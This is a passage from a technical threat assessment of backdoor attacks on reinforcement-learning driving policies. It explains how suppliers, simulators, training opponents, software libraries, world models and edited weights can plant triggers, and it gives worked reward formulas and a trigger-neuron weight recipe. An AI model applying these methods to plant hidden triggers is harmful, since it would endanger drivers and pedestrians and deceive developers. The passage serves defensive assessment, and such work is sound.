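| Learned world model | The supplier of the model or of its training videos | Predicted observations and transitions, sometimes rewards | Predictions that differ from real recordings when the trigger is present | Simulated control tasks; a driving planner trained by imitation |
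| Fleet recordings | Data staff and outside suppliers | Stored observations, actions and rewards | Edited frames; sensors that disagree with each other | Altered driving videos, used to train a world model |
| Labelling firm | Annotators, and whoever runs their tools | Labels for perception, and rewards or actions where people supply them | Disagreement with a second annotator | Traffic-sign classifiers |
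| Training partner | The author of the partner's policy | The learner's next state and reward, through ordinary moves | Sudden bad play by the partner; extra code beside its weights | Agents in Atari games |
| Pretrained network | Whoever trained, repackaged or re-uploaded it | The starting weights | A file that differs from the original author's copy | Atari agents with edited weights |
| Shared software component | Its maintainers, and anyone who can substitute another package | Whatever passes through the component | Code that differs from the official release; stored steps that differ from what the environment sent | Atari agents trained with a tampered buffer |

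### Altering steps as they happen, or afterwards

An attacker with *inner-loop access* alters steps while the policy is driving. Rathbun and colleagues describe the sequence in the SleeperNets paper. The attacker sees the state before the policy does and may add the trigger to it. The policy picks an action, and the attacker then sets the reward for that action. In some versions the attacker also swaps the action before the environment carries it out. The attacker must do all of this within one time step, without knowing how the episode will end.

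An attacker with *outer-loop access* can wait until an episode ends before altering it. The policy drives the whole episode, and the training program stores it as a list of states, actions and rewards. The attacker reads the list, picks a small share of the steps, adds the trigger to the observations in those steps and rewrites their rewards. The altered episode then goes into the replay memory or, with an algorithm like PPO, straight into the next update.

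An attacker who knows how an episode ended can choose a false reward more accurately. In the crude parking scheme, with 100 for parking, −100 for touching anything and a discount factor of 0.99, an attacker might want to alter a step at which the car is halfway into the bay. If the car parks 20 steps later, the return from the next step onwards is 100 × 0.99¹⁹, or 82.6. If it scrapes the neighbouring car at that point instead, the return is −82.6. An inner-loop attacker doesn't know which will happen and has to guess how large a false reward to give, whereas an outer-loop attacker can get the return from the recorded episode and size the change to match. This is how the SleeperNets attack could work with fewer than 0.05% of the steps altered.

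Two papers from the same group differ on how much access this takes. The SleeperNets paper treats the two kinds of attack as requiring the same access, because it assumes that the attacker has already broken into the machine on which the policy trains and can reach stored episodes as easily as live ones. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues instead assume that the attacker publishes a simulator and never touches the victim's machine. A simulator is part of the inner loop by design, since it receives every action and returns every next state. The stored episodes are in the memory of the victim's own training program, and reaching them from outside often takes malware that can read and write that memory. This later paper is the better guide for an assessor, because most of the people on the list are suppliers who have not broken into the victim's machine.

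A simulator's author may lack access to the rewards. MuJoCo and PyBullet, two common robotics simulators, return only the next state, and the developer's own code computes the reward. Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, works without seeing or changing rewards. Parking simulators can give their authors more influence. In ParkingWorld, the simulated scene provides both the overlap and clearance figures in the reward and the exact maps that train the critic.

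### A tampered buffer and edited weights

Besides using malware, an attacker can reach stored experience through an imported software library. PPO and similar algorithms hold recent steps in a *rollout buffer* until the next update. Developers usually import the buffer from a library and rarely read its code, partly because small changes to such code can ruin training. In an attack they call TrojanentRL, Vyas and colleagues replaced the buffer with a version that checks each image for a white patch in the corner. When it finds one, it changes observations and rewards so that the policy learns the attacker's response. The attack leaves the developer's training script, network and simulator unchanged.

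Developers often retrain a network they suspect has a backdoor, but retraining with the compromised buffer plants the backdoor again, even in a network with a new architecture and fresh weights. Vyas and colleagues conclude that TrojanentRL defeats every defence that relies on retraining, but this holds only if the defender retrains with the same library. Retraining from scratch with a clean copy of the buffer should remove the backdoor, so the assessor has to know which version of each component the developer used to train the network.

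Another attack, InfrectroRL, requires no training. The attacker downloads a finished policy, edits some of its weights and uploads it again under a similar name. The edit turns one neuron in each layer into a switch. In the first layer, the attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger, then chooses the remaining weights and the bias so that only the trigger pattern produces an output. For example, a trigger of four white pixels with brightness 1 could have a weight of 10 for each pixel and a bias of −39.9. When the trigger is in view, the neuron's input is 40 − 39.9 = 0.1, so it fires. If the four pixels have a brightness of 0.98, the input is 39.2 − 39.9 = −0.7, and the neuron outputs nothing. Later layers amplify the signal and suppress the other actions, so the policy chooses the target action.

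Vyas and colleagues ran both attacks on six Atari games, with 150 test episodes each, and compared them with TrojDRL, which needs access to the whole training code.

| Game | Success, TrojDRL | Success, TrojanentRL | Success, InfrectroRL | Benign return kept, TrojanentRL | Benign return kept, InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 26.9% | 29.9% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
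| Qbert | 32.9% | 31.3% | 100% | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Space Invaders | 26.8% | 23.5% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% | 96.7% | 100% | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.3% | 94.4% |

TrojanentRL does about as well as TrojDRL with much less access, but it fails around seven times in ten in three of the six games. In Seaquest it also lowers the policy's benign return by a quarter, which an ordinary test should show. InfrectroRL is far more reliable, and it withstood two published defences. After a defence called SHINE was applied in Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, the TrojDRL policy scored 20.9 and the InfrectroRL policy scored −20.4.

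Neither result applies directly to a car. In an Atari game, the attacker can write exact values into the image. A camera that films a sticker on a garage wall will rarely reproduce four pixels to within 2% of the intended brightness. The attacker could make the switch less strict, but then an ordinary scene would be more likely to set it off.

### A training partner that loses on purpose

When a policy learns among other agents, one of those agents can plant the backdoor. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Liu, Cullen and colleagues built an opponent that does this using only legal moves. They assume that a developer downloads a pretrained opponent to train the policy against. The opponent cannot read or change the learner's observations, rewards or weights, and it receives only what an honest opponent would.

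The attacker trains three networks in advance. One plays to win. Another tries to lose as fast as possible from any position: in Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head onto the other player's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. The third is a detector that works out the learner's last action from the change between frames, with more than 99.5% accuracy. During the learner's training, the opponent then behaves as follows:

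1. It plays to win. At each step there is a small chance, 3% in the main experiments, that it starts the trigger, which is four steps of doing nothing.
2. After the trigger it plays to win again, while the detector follows the learner's next four actions.
3. If those actions match the target sequence, the opponent switches to losing until it has given away a set amount of reward. If they don't match, it carries on playing to win.

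The learner's reward function stays as its developer wrote it. In a zero-sum game, an opponent that collapses right after the learner performs the target sequence makes that sequence look like an excellent response to the trigger.

Liu and colleagues tested three Atari games with two learning algorithms, PPO and DQN (which learns the value of each action and picks the highest). They also compared a CNN, which receives the last ten frames, with an LSTM, which also carries a memory of earlier frames. The returns below are for the LSTM, and each column shows a different share of time the opponent spends on the trigger.

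| Game and algorithm | Trigger success, CNN | Trigger success, LSTM | Return, no trigger | Return, trigger 10% of the time | Return, trigger 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PPO | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Pong, DQN | 31.4% | 39.0% | 14.0 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Boxing, PPO | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Boxing, DQN | 33.8% | 86.5% | 80.5 | 65.8 | 27.4 |
| Surround, PPO | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
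| Surround, DQN | 53.4% | 84.4% | 9.3 | 5.4 | 1.3 |

The abstract reports that 3% data corruption gives a peak success rate above 90% and cuts returns by 80%, but only one of the twelve settings exceeds 90%. The 80% loss requires an opponent that spends nearly a third of the match on the trigger; when the opponent spent 5% of the match on it, the same Boxing policy lost only 9% of its return. The 3% is the chance of starting a trigger, not the share of steps affected. In the published pseudocode, the opponent has this chance of starting one at every step while it plays to win, so a trigger starts after about 33 steps on average and then lasts four. Roughly one step in ten is therefore a trigger step, not counting the steps on which the opponent loses deliberately.

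The attack can also lower performance in normal play. In Pong with PPO and the plain network, the return without any trigger fell from 18.9 in clean training to 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would not notice, because the training curves stay within the range of ordinary runs. Their example is the LSTM version of Pong, where the curves do look alike. But a developer who had already trained the plain network against a trusted opponent would have reason to be suspicious.

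Even so, the attack is effective with very little access. In Boxing, its success rate was close to the 93.6% of BACKDOORL, whose attacker builds the victim's policy directly. The backdoor also survived training against a varied set of opponents. Another 128,000 steps against normal players lowered the success rate in Surround only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Smaller experiments extended the method to four-player games, teammates and continuous actions.

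None of the experiments involved driving, where a neighbouring car can make room or block the way but cannot hand over the reward for parking. The results hint that this difference matters, since the LSTM policies were least vulnerable in Pong, where a player can do well while ignoring the opponent. CoPark avoids outside partners altogether by filling the car park with copies of its own policy. If a developer does use other parties' traffic agents for variety, agents supplied as weights alone are safer than those that come with their own program. The malicious opponent has to keep a running total of its own reward and switch between behaviours, and Liu and colleagues concede that this takes slightly more than a plain neural network can do.

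### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

REAP's best results on a real car came from scenes built by Gaussian splatting. The software starts with photographs taken from known positions. It represents the scene as soft ellipsoids, called Gaussians, and adjusts them until their projected image matches the photographs, adding more where detail is missing. It can then render the scene from positions where no photograph was taken, which a simulator needs when a half-trained policy drives somewhere unexpected.

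An attacker can therefore alter either the photographs or the finished scene. *GaussTrap* (Hong and Yu, 2025) exploits the step that adds Gaussians, making extra ones accumulate in a chosen spot so that false content appears from selected viewpoints while the other views stay realistic. *StealthAttack* (2025) similarly aims to make an illusory object appear in one target view. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) alters finished scenes, including files from public repositories, to deceive the models that later interpret the images. Its test cases are vehicles seen from above and stop signs seen from the ground.

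Each of these attacks must alter scenes one at a time. *GhostSplat* (2026) instead targets the networks that turn a few photographs into a whole scene in a single pass. A backdoor in such a network can affect every scene its users build, including scenes the attacker has never seen, and the false content stays consistent across viewpoints.

All four attacks target the rendered scene or models that interpret it. Whether the damage would reach a policy that learns to drive in that scene has to be inferred. An object visible from a single viewpoint would probably do little, because a car reversing into a bay passes through dozens of viewpoints and the object would appear for only a step or two. Content that is consistent across viewpoints, like GhostSplat's, would stay visible longer, but it would still change only the observations if the simulator computes collisions from a separate obstacle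 map. The danger then is that the images and the map disagree. If a kind of bollard appears in the images but not in the map, the policy can drive through it without penalty and may learn to ignore such bollards. Comparing rendered images with the obstacle map is therefore a check that takes little effort for any scene obtained from outside.

### Learned world models

A *world model* is a network trained on data to act as a simulator. It predicts what comes next, given the current observation and an action. Developers can train a policy inside these predictions, as the Dreamer family of algorithms does, or let a planner test many action sequences in the model and carry out the best one. In both cases, the network replaces the transition dynamics. Large world models are expensive to train, so users will increasingly download a *checkpoint*, a file of weights that someone else has trained.

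Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) show in *When the World Lies* that a malicious world-model checkpoint can plant a backdoor in a policy even when the developer writes the reward, trains the policy from scratch on clean data and never encounters the trigger. Most such models compress each image into a short internal code. The attacker picks one ordinary code as an anchor and trains the model to produce it for any image that contains the trigger. The attacker also distorts the model's predictions around the anchor, so that a target action keeps the imagined car or robot safely where it is and every other action leads to a worthless state it cannot leave. A policy trained in this model therefore learns to take the target action at the anchor, and after deployment it takes that action when the trigger appears.

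In the strongest settings, the policy took the target action on every triggered step and returned to normal once the trigger disappeared. The policies kept at least about 75% of their success on clean tasks. A 25% loss would be obvious in a comparison with a clean version of the same model, but a developer who downloads a checkpoint usually doesn't have one. Moderate further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. The attacker does need to know whether the victim will train a policy or use a planner, because each requires different distortions. Riaño and colleagues also inserted the trigger into the images digitally and did not test a printed one. *TrojanWorld* (2026) covers both policy training and planning with a physical trigger, and no repair it tested removed the backdoor completely while preserving normal performance.

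In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) describe an attack of this type that reached a driving planner. They poisoned VaViM, a video model that predicts the next few frames from a car's front camera. The planner, VaVAM, turns VaViM's internal predictions into a path. They edited 5% of the training clips (about 1,400 of 28,130), inserting an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and leaving the last four unchanged. The rider vanishes halfway through each edited clip, so VaViM learned to predict that such riders disappear. In test clips with the rider in view, VaViM predicted a clear road 92.5% of the time, the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped 90.3% of the time, and both happened 86.2% of the time. The planner was trained on clean paths, so a check of its own training data would have found nothing wrong.

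However, VaVAM learns by imitation, and these figures come from recorded clips in which the car's choices had no effect on what came next. The experiment shows that the false prediction affects the planned path, but it doesn't show a collision or how a policy trained by reinforcement learning inside the model would behave. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a possible way for the problem to spread further, in which one poisoned generator produces many training episodes and these contaminate policies whose developers had no contact with the original attack.

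### Recordings, labels and rented machines

Many parties usually handle fleet recordings before training, and BadDreamer indicates how little an attacker has to change in them. For offline reinforcement learning, each recorded step also needs a reward. A supplier can rewrite the rewards directly if they come with the recordings, but if the developer computes them from the recordings, the supplier can influence them only by altering the recorded events. Liu and colleagues list one attack on offline datasets, BAFFLE, in which the attacker alters both observations and rewards.

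Labelling firms matter even for a policy that learns from reward, because many end-to-end policies still contain parts that learn from labels. REAP, for example, depends on its map-prediction tasks. Its simulator supplies the correct maps for these, but a developer who trained the same parts on real recordings would need people or other software to draw them. The nearest demonstrations concern perception. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) lists backdoors in traffic-sign classifiers, lidar object detection and lane detection. A poisoned lane detector is very different from a poisoned parking policy, but if the actor uses features from that detector, the detector's errors carry over into the policy.

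Cloud providers have the widest access of anyone on the list, because the rented machine holds the simulator, the stored episodes and the weights. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* names them as potential attackers, and Vyas and colleagues include operators of machine-learning services in their supply chain. An attacker with this access does not need a subtle method. BACKDOORL, an attack on game-playing agents, assumes this much control, as if the customer had handed over the entire training job. The obstacles for a provider are more legal and commercial than technical, and a customer's main protection is to keep enough records to repeat the training elsewhere.

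### Which production cars use reinforcement learning

Demontis and colleagues write that companies such as Waymo and Tesla use reinforcement learning in their self-driving cars. They mention this in passing to motivate their survey, and cite another publication for it. The remark does not specify whether the learned part steers the car, plans a route or only helps with testing, or what experience it trained on. It also does not establish that either company sells or operates an end-to-end policy trained by reinforcement learning. The ParkingWorld trials used a production car, the Changan CS55, but the policy it ran was experimental.

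An assessor would have to ask the maker where the training experience came from and who could alter it, because outsiders can often learn little about either. Vyas and colleagues cite Baidu's Apollo as a system whose training configuration is private. Secrecy makes it harder for an outsider to poison the training, but it doesn't protect against suppliers or someone who edits the weights afterwards. The list of sources also needs updating after the car goes on sale. Demontis and colleagues note that makers may update a mature policy periodically, and each update can bring in new recordings, new components or a different pretrained network.

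### Whether anyone has done it

Fernández Llorca and colleagues reported in 2024 that they knew of no poisoning incident involving automated vehicles, from the media or from earlier research. They rank the evidence for each kind of attack on four levels:

- Level I is an attack on a type of model that cars use, but on an unrelated task.
- Level II is an attack on a relevant task, such as recognising traffic signs.
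- Level III adds a test on a vehicle or a similar testbed.
- Level IV is an attack on a car on the road.

Five of the six poisoning attacks in their table are at level II. The sixth, a lane-detection backdoor tested on a small vehicle, reaches level III, and none reaches level IV. The closest later result for reinforcement learning is Daze's small robot at a mock intersection, which would also be level III at most.

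The 2024 statement is too old to settle the matter for 2026, so anyone who relies on it should check for newer cases. The real incidents that Vyas and colleagues cite in 2025 all concern ordinary software. In one, attackers published a malicious package called torchtriton, which the installer chose over the genuine one when developers set up a test version of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Another, AIJacking, exploited how the model repository Hugging Face handled renamed projects. A tampered buffer or an edited network could reach a car maker by either route, though neither incident involved a poisoned policy.

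A lack of reported incidents is also weaker evidence against backdoors than against other attacks because, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out, a backdoor is easy to overlook. If a car with a backdoored policy crashed, investigators would find a policy that had passed its tests and then made one bad decision. They could not distinguish this from an ordinary failure unless they knew about the trigger.

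## Why a policy that maximises reward learns the planted behaviour

To plant a backdoor, an attacker only has to change the decision problem so that the best policy drives normally when the trigger is absent and takes the target action when it is present. The attacker doesn't have to interfere with the learning algorithm's search for that policy.

One policy can do both because an observation with the trigger is a different input from the same observation without it. The network can learn that full speed in reverse is a good action when there is a sticker on the wall and a bad one when there isn't. At any step, the value of an action is

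Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The policy obeys the trigger if this sum is higher for the target action than for any other. The attacker can raise it by changing the reward, the next state, or the training data's record of which action the policy took.

The first attacks changed rewards. *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (February 2019) used two training environments. In the normal one, the agent always received the user's rewards. In the other, a trigger appeared at a random step, and the agent received the attacker's rewards from then on. The attacker had to run both environments and switch between them according to the agent's performance. TrojDRL, which followed a month later, alters only the steps on which the trigger appears.

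### A fixed bonus for obeying

On a triggered step, TrojDRL gives the agent a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for anything else. Suppose that a car is reversing towards a bay with a pedestrian behind it. Braking leads to a state worth 9, and accelerating, the target action, leads to a state worth −10. With γ at 0.99, the two actions are worth:

- accelerate: 1 + 0.99 × (−10) = −8.9
- brake: −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91

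The agent brakes, so the attack fails. With a bonus and penalty of size c, the agent obeys only if

2c > γ × (value after disobeying − value after obeying)

The right-hand side here is 0.99 × 19, or 18.81, so c would have to exceed 9.4. In many Atari games a single wrong move does little harm, because the player can correct it on the next step. If accelerating led to a state worth 8.9, the action would be worth 9.81 in total, and a bonus of 1 would be more than enough. A fixed bonus is therefore least effective where the target action does the most damage, which is where an attacker targeting a car would most want it to work.

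A larger bonus creates a different problem, because the agent can collect it repeatedly. In the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues construct a small decision problem with a fast and a slow path to the same finish. Under fixed reward poisoning, the slow path yields more total reward because it gives the agent more chances to earn the bonus.

The same could happen in a car park. Suppose parking earns a reward of 10, the trigger appears on 2% of steps, and there is an empty lane where one step of acceleration does no harm. A car that circles in the lane forever earns 0.02 × c per step, which adds up to 2c with discounting. Once c exceeds 5, circling earns more than parking. The pedestrian example needed a bonus above 9.4, so no fixed bonus would produce both the planted behaviour and normal parking at this poisoning rate. The same conflict arose for TrojDRL in the car-racing game.

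A stronger version of TrojDRL sometimes replaces the agent's action with the target action during training. This guarantees that the agent experiences the target action, but a car forced to accelerate still hits the pedestrian. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) prove in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that forcing the target action does not increase that action's expected return.

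*BadRL*, by Cui, Han and colleagues, aims for very sparse poisoning. It uses a pre-trained value network to find the states where the target action does the most harm. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the attacker needs full access to the victim's decision problem to train that network. *BadRL* also keeps fixed rewards, and by the inequality above, the states it selects need the largest bonus.

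### How SleeperNets offsets future value

SleeperNets removes the dependence on what happens next. On a triggered step, it sets the reward to 1 for the target action or 0 for any other action, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state:

r = (1 if a = a⁺, otherwise 0) − γV(s′)

The learning algorithm adds γV(s′) back when it computes the value of the action, so the two terms cancel. For the pedestrian example:

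| Reward scheme | Reward for accelerating | Value of accelerating | Reward for braking | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, ±1 | 1 | −8.9 | −1 | 7.91 |
| SleeperNets | 10.9 | 1 | −8.91 | 0 |
| SleeperNets, with rewards limited to ±1 | 1 | −8.9 | −1 | 7.91 |

In the second row, accelerating is worth 1 and braking is worth 0, however bad the crash. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the value of any triggered state equals the probability that the policy takes the target action there. A policy that takes that action 70% of the time gets 0.7, and only a policy that always takes it gets the maximum of 1.

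This also affects the preceding step. Without the trigger, the state before the pedestrian has a value of 8.91, because the car would brake. With the trigger its value is only 1, so any action that led there would look worse than it is. SleeperNets corrects this by adding the discounted difference, 0.99 × 7.91 ≈ 7.83, to the reward of the preceding step. Every policy then has the same value in untriggered states as it would have in the original problem, so a policy that is optimal in the altered problem also drives optimally when there is no trigger.

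The guarantees assume that the attacker knows the value of every state. In practice, the attack estimates these values from completed episodes, so it needs outer-loop access. The proofs also assume that triggered observations never occur naturally. If the trigger were an ordinary traffic cone, the altered rewards would conflict with unaltered rewards from scenes that naturally contain cones. Rathbun and colleagues expect the attack to still work as long as such scenes are rare in training.

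### How Q-Incept works within reward limits

Many training programs clip or rescale rewards to a narrow range, which undoes the offset in SleeperNets. In the third row of the table, the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1. The reward of 10.9 becomes 1 and the reward of −8.91 becomes −1, so the attack becomes the fixed scheme that failed.

Rathbun and colleagues use an example to show that the problem is general. One action earns 1 on every later step, and the target action ends the episode. With γ at 0.99, the first action is worth 99. If rewards are clipped at 1, no reward for the target action can match that, and the gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Without clipping, the false rewards are easy to spot. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where unpoisoned rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. A rule that flags anything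 outside the unpoisoned range would catch these without false alarms.

The Q-Incept attack changes the recorded action instead of relying on large rewards. After an episode ends, it selects steps that led to a high return, adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. In the pedestrian example, the car brakes and reaches a state worth 9, but the altered record shows it accelerating with the trigger in view. Accelerating at the trigger now appears to be worth 0.99 × 9, or 8.91, the same as braking, so a small change that keeps rewards within their normal range is enough to make accelerating appear better.

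The attacker chooses which steps to poison by training a separate network that estimates the value of each action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if these values are exact, this kind of attack succeeds in any decision problem while leaving normal behaviour optimal. They tested the attack on Atari games, network defence, a navigation task and a simplified driving task, and report a 100% success rate in several of these environments under limited rewards.

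Q-Incept works only with discrete actions. It would fit a design like CoPark, which chooses from 91 pairs of acceleration and steering, more easily than ParkingWorld, which outputs continuous values. The altered records also contradict the car's motion, because the stored action is to accelerate but the next observation shows the car slowing down.

Limits on the size of rewards protect a parking policy less than they protect an Atari agent. In the crude parking scheme, rewards and state values both lie between −100 and 100. A false reward of 100 for taking the target action gives that action a value of at least 100 − 99 = 1, even if it leads to the worst possible state. A false reward of −100 for any other action gives that action a value of at most −100 + 99 = −1. TrojDRL's method would therefore work in every state using only rewards within the normal range, and at poisoning rates below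 1%, circling to collect the false reward would not be worthwhile. To detect the false rewards, the developer would have to check whether the car had actually parked on each step that earned 100.

### How Daze makes disobedience costly

Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, doesn't read or change rewards, so it can only influence training through the next state. It exploits the fact that acting at random gives poor results in almost any task.

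The simulator works correctly on most steps, but on a small share of them, β, it adds the trigger to the observation. If the policy takes the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and the episode continues normally. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. Rathbun and colleagues call the car "dazed" during this period. The laws of motion stay the same throughout, but while the car is dazed, the executed action no longer depends on the one the policy chose.

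Suppose the car is halfway into the bay, in a state worth 9, when the trigger appears. If the policy takes the target action, which is to accelerate, the car carries on parking and the value stays at 9. If the policy brakes, the simulator turns the wheels at random for about a second, which leaves the car crooked and close to its neighbour, in a state worth perhaps 2. The policy therefore learns to accelerate at the trigger. The developer's reward function is working correctly, and it is the reason the random driving lowers the value.

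During this training, accelerating at the trigger never speeds up the car, although it would speed up a real one. The simulator responds as though the policy had taken its normal action, so training never exposes the policy to the consequences of the target action.

Two theorems describe the best policy in the altered problem:

- Every optimal policy takes the target action whenever the trigger is present.
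- Every optimal policy is also optimal in the original problem when the trigger is absent.

The second follows almost directly from the first, because a policy that always obeys never becomes dazed, so the problem it solves is effectively the original one.

Both theorems assume that random action is never part of the best way to do the task. Formally, for any policy that does no better than random action in some state, there must be another policy that does better than random everywhere and has a higher value in every state. The assumption can fail in individual states, for example where the agent can take either of two equally long routes. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work as long as the dazed agent may go on to reach a state where random action is harmful. Parking easily meets this condition, because a car in a narrow bay cannot steer at random for long without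 touching something. In the middle of an empty car park, a second of random steering does very little harm, so training would give the policy less incentive to perform the planted behaviour there.

The theorems concern optimal policies, but a real training run only approximates one, so the details of the algorithm can affect the result. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Angel or Demon* that most studies of these backdoors use plain versions of the algorithms. Modern agents usually include plasticity interventions, which help a network keep learning late in training.

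### What Daze achieved in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues first tested Daze with PPO in three continuous-control tasks from MuJoCo: Half Cheetah (a running figure with two legs), Hopper (a single hopping leg) and Reacher (an arm with two joints). The target action was −1 on every motor, which makes Half Cheetah and Hopper fall over or stop. An action counted as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained policies for two robot tasks of their own in PyBullet. In Intersection, a wheeled robot has to wait for another robot before crossing. In Waiter, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table.

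The trigger appeared on 1% of training steps in all five tasks. Each result below is an average over five training runs:

| Task | Success, Daze | Success, TrojDRL | Success, SleeperNets | Benign return, Daze | Return after clean training | Additional dazed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 | 2.0% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 | 0.3% |
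| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |
| Intersection (simulated) | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 | 2.3% |
| Waiter (simulated) | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 | 1.7% |

The 1% covers only the steps that show the trigger. With the dazed steps included, Daze altered about 3.3% of training in Intersection, compared with 1% for the other two attacks. Rathbun and colleagues say that higher poisoning rates did not help those attacks and often lowered their benign return.

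The poor results of TrojDRL and SleeperNets in MuJoCo don't prove that changing rewards is a weak method. Both attacks were designed for tasks with discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues, who had to extend them to continuous ones, acknowledge that better extensions may be possible. SleeperNets reached 99.8% in Intersection, but its benign return fell to 158.6 and varied widely between runs.

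Daze's benign returns were close to those of clean training, though about 5% lower in Intersection and 11% lower in Waiter. In Waiter, the standard deviation across poisoned policies was 89.1, larger than the 48.6 drop in return, so the drop could be due to chance. A developer who trained only one policy would have little reason to suspect poisoning.

The success rate in Intersection is hard to interpret because the published results do not include how often a clean policy takes the target action when the trigger is in view. The target action is full speed ahead, which a clean policy also takes once the other robot has gone, so some triggered steps would count as successes even without a backdoor. This is less of a problem in Half Cheetah and Hopper, where the target action makes the figure fall over or stop.

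The length of the punishment mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. Daze makes the dazed period proportional to the distance between the policy's action and the target, multiplied by a factor k. The main experiments used a k of 8. The largest possible distance is 2, so a completely wrong action led to 16 random steps. For a controller that works ten times a second, this would be 1.6 seconds. In Hopper, the success rate changed as follows:

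| Factor k | Trigger on 0.25% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| 16 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

With a k of 16, a trigger on one step in 400 was enough for 95.2%. With triggers on 2% of steps, the same punishment lowered the benign return to 1,407.7, about a third below clean training. Hopper results also varied between runs with the same settings. Two sets of five runs, both with a k of 8 and a 1% trigger rate, had average benign returns of 2,321.5 and 1,926.3, one above the clean policy's average and the other below it.

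Switching from PPO to TD3, which learns from stored steps and uses two critics, raised success to between 99.5% and 100% in the three MuJoCo tasks. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3's critics learn directly that dazed states have a low value, whereas PPO has to estimate this from noisier returns. The benign return did not fall in Half Cheetah or Reacher. Hopper's clean return under TD3 is probably a copying error, because it and its standard deviation are identical to those listed under PPO.

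TD3 is a close relative of soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind ParkingWorld and REAP, so those methods could be vulnerable too. Their critics might protect them, because they receive the simulator's exact maps instead of camera images. If a trigger appeared only in the images, the critic could not distinguish a triggered state from an ordinary one. It would rate accelerating in front of an obstacle as bad in both cases, and the actor would learn to brake. However, the simulator also supplies the maps, so a malicious author could add the trigger to them. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* does not test a critic like this.

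Daze also works with discrete actions. In four Atari games, with the trigger on 0.3% of steps, it succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time with PPO. SleeperNets and Q-Incept, which both need access to rewards, succeeded 99.2% to 100% of the time. With DQN in Breakout, Daze's success rate fell to 74.1% and varied a lot between runs, but putting the trigger on 1% of steps raised it to 90.1%.

In the same comparison, TrojDRL has a 98.5% success rate in Breakout, where Vyas and colleagues measured 26.9%. Rathbun and colleagues used a bonus of 5 and forced the target action during training, and such settings may explain much of the difference. A TrojDRL success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

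### The tests on real robots

Rathbun and colleagues also ran policies poisoned by Daze on real robots, which they believe was the first time a reinforcement learning backdoor carried over from a simulator to hardware. Two Turtlebot2 robots performed the Intersection task, and a Fetch robot performed Waiter. Each policy received the last eight 84-by-84-pixel images from a depth camera. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling in front of the robot. The simulator had varied the shape's position, size and depth values during training so that the policy would recognise an imperfect copy.

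In the videos, the Intersection robot normally waits for the other robot and then crosses. When the foam trigger is in view, it drives forward and hits the other robot. In one case it begins to stop, then carries on when the trigger comes into view. The Waiter robot normally drives slowly to the table, but with the trigger it turns sharply left into a wall and drops the ball. Recorded speeds show the same change. With the trigger, the Intersection robot accelerates and almost never turns, while the Waiter robot turns left almost all the time.

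The paper and its appendix don't report how many real-robot runs were done or their success rate. The 92.3% and 93.2% come from simulation. The speed plots are based on two runs per task, which may mean one with the trigger and one without. This evidence is enough to show that the transfer can happen, but not how often it would.

The conditions also favoured transfer from simulation to reality. Rathbun and colleagues built the real and simulated rooms to nearly the same size and surrounded both with plain walls. Depth images contain no colour, shadows or reflections, which account for much of the visual difference between a simulator and a real car park. An attacker would gain little from a backdoor in a policy like REAP's CARLA-trained version, which never parked the real car. As simulators become more realistic, normal driving transfers better, and a planted response to a visible object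 probably does too.

### Changed dynamics without a trigger

Daze alters the dynamics only around the trigger. An attacker can also alter them everywhere, in which case the policy learns to drive differently even without a trigger.

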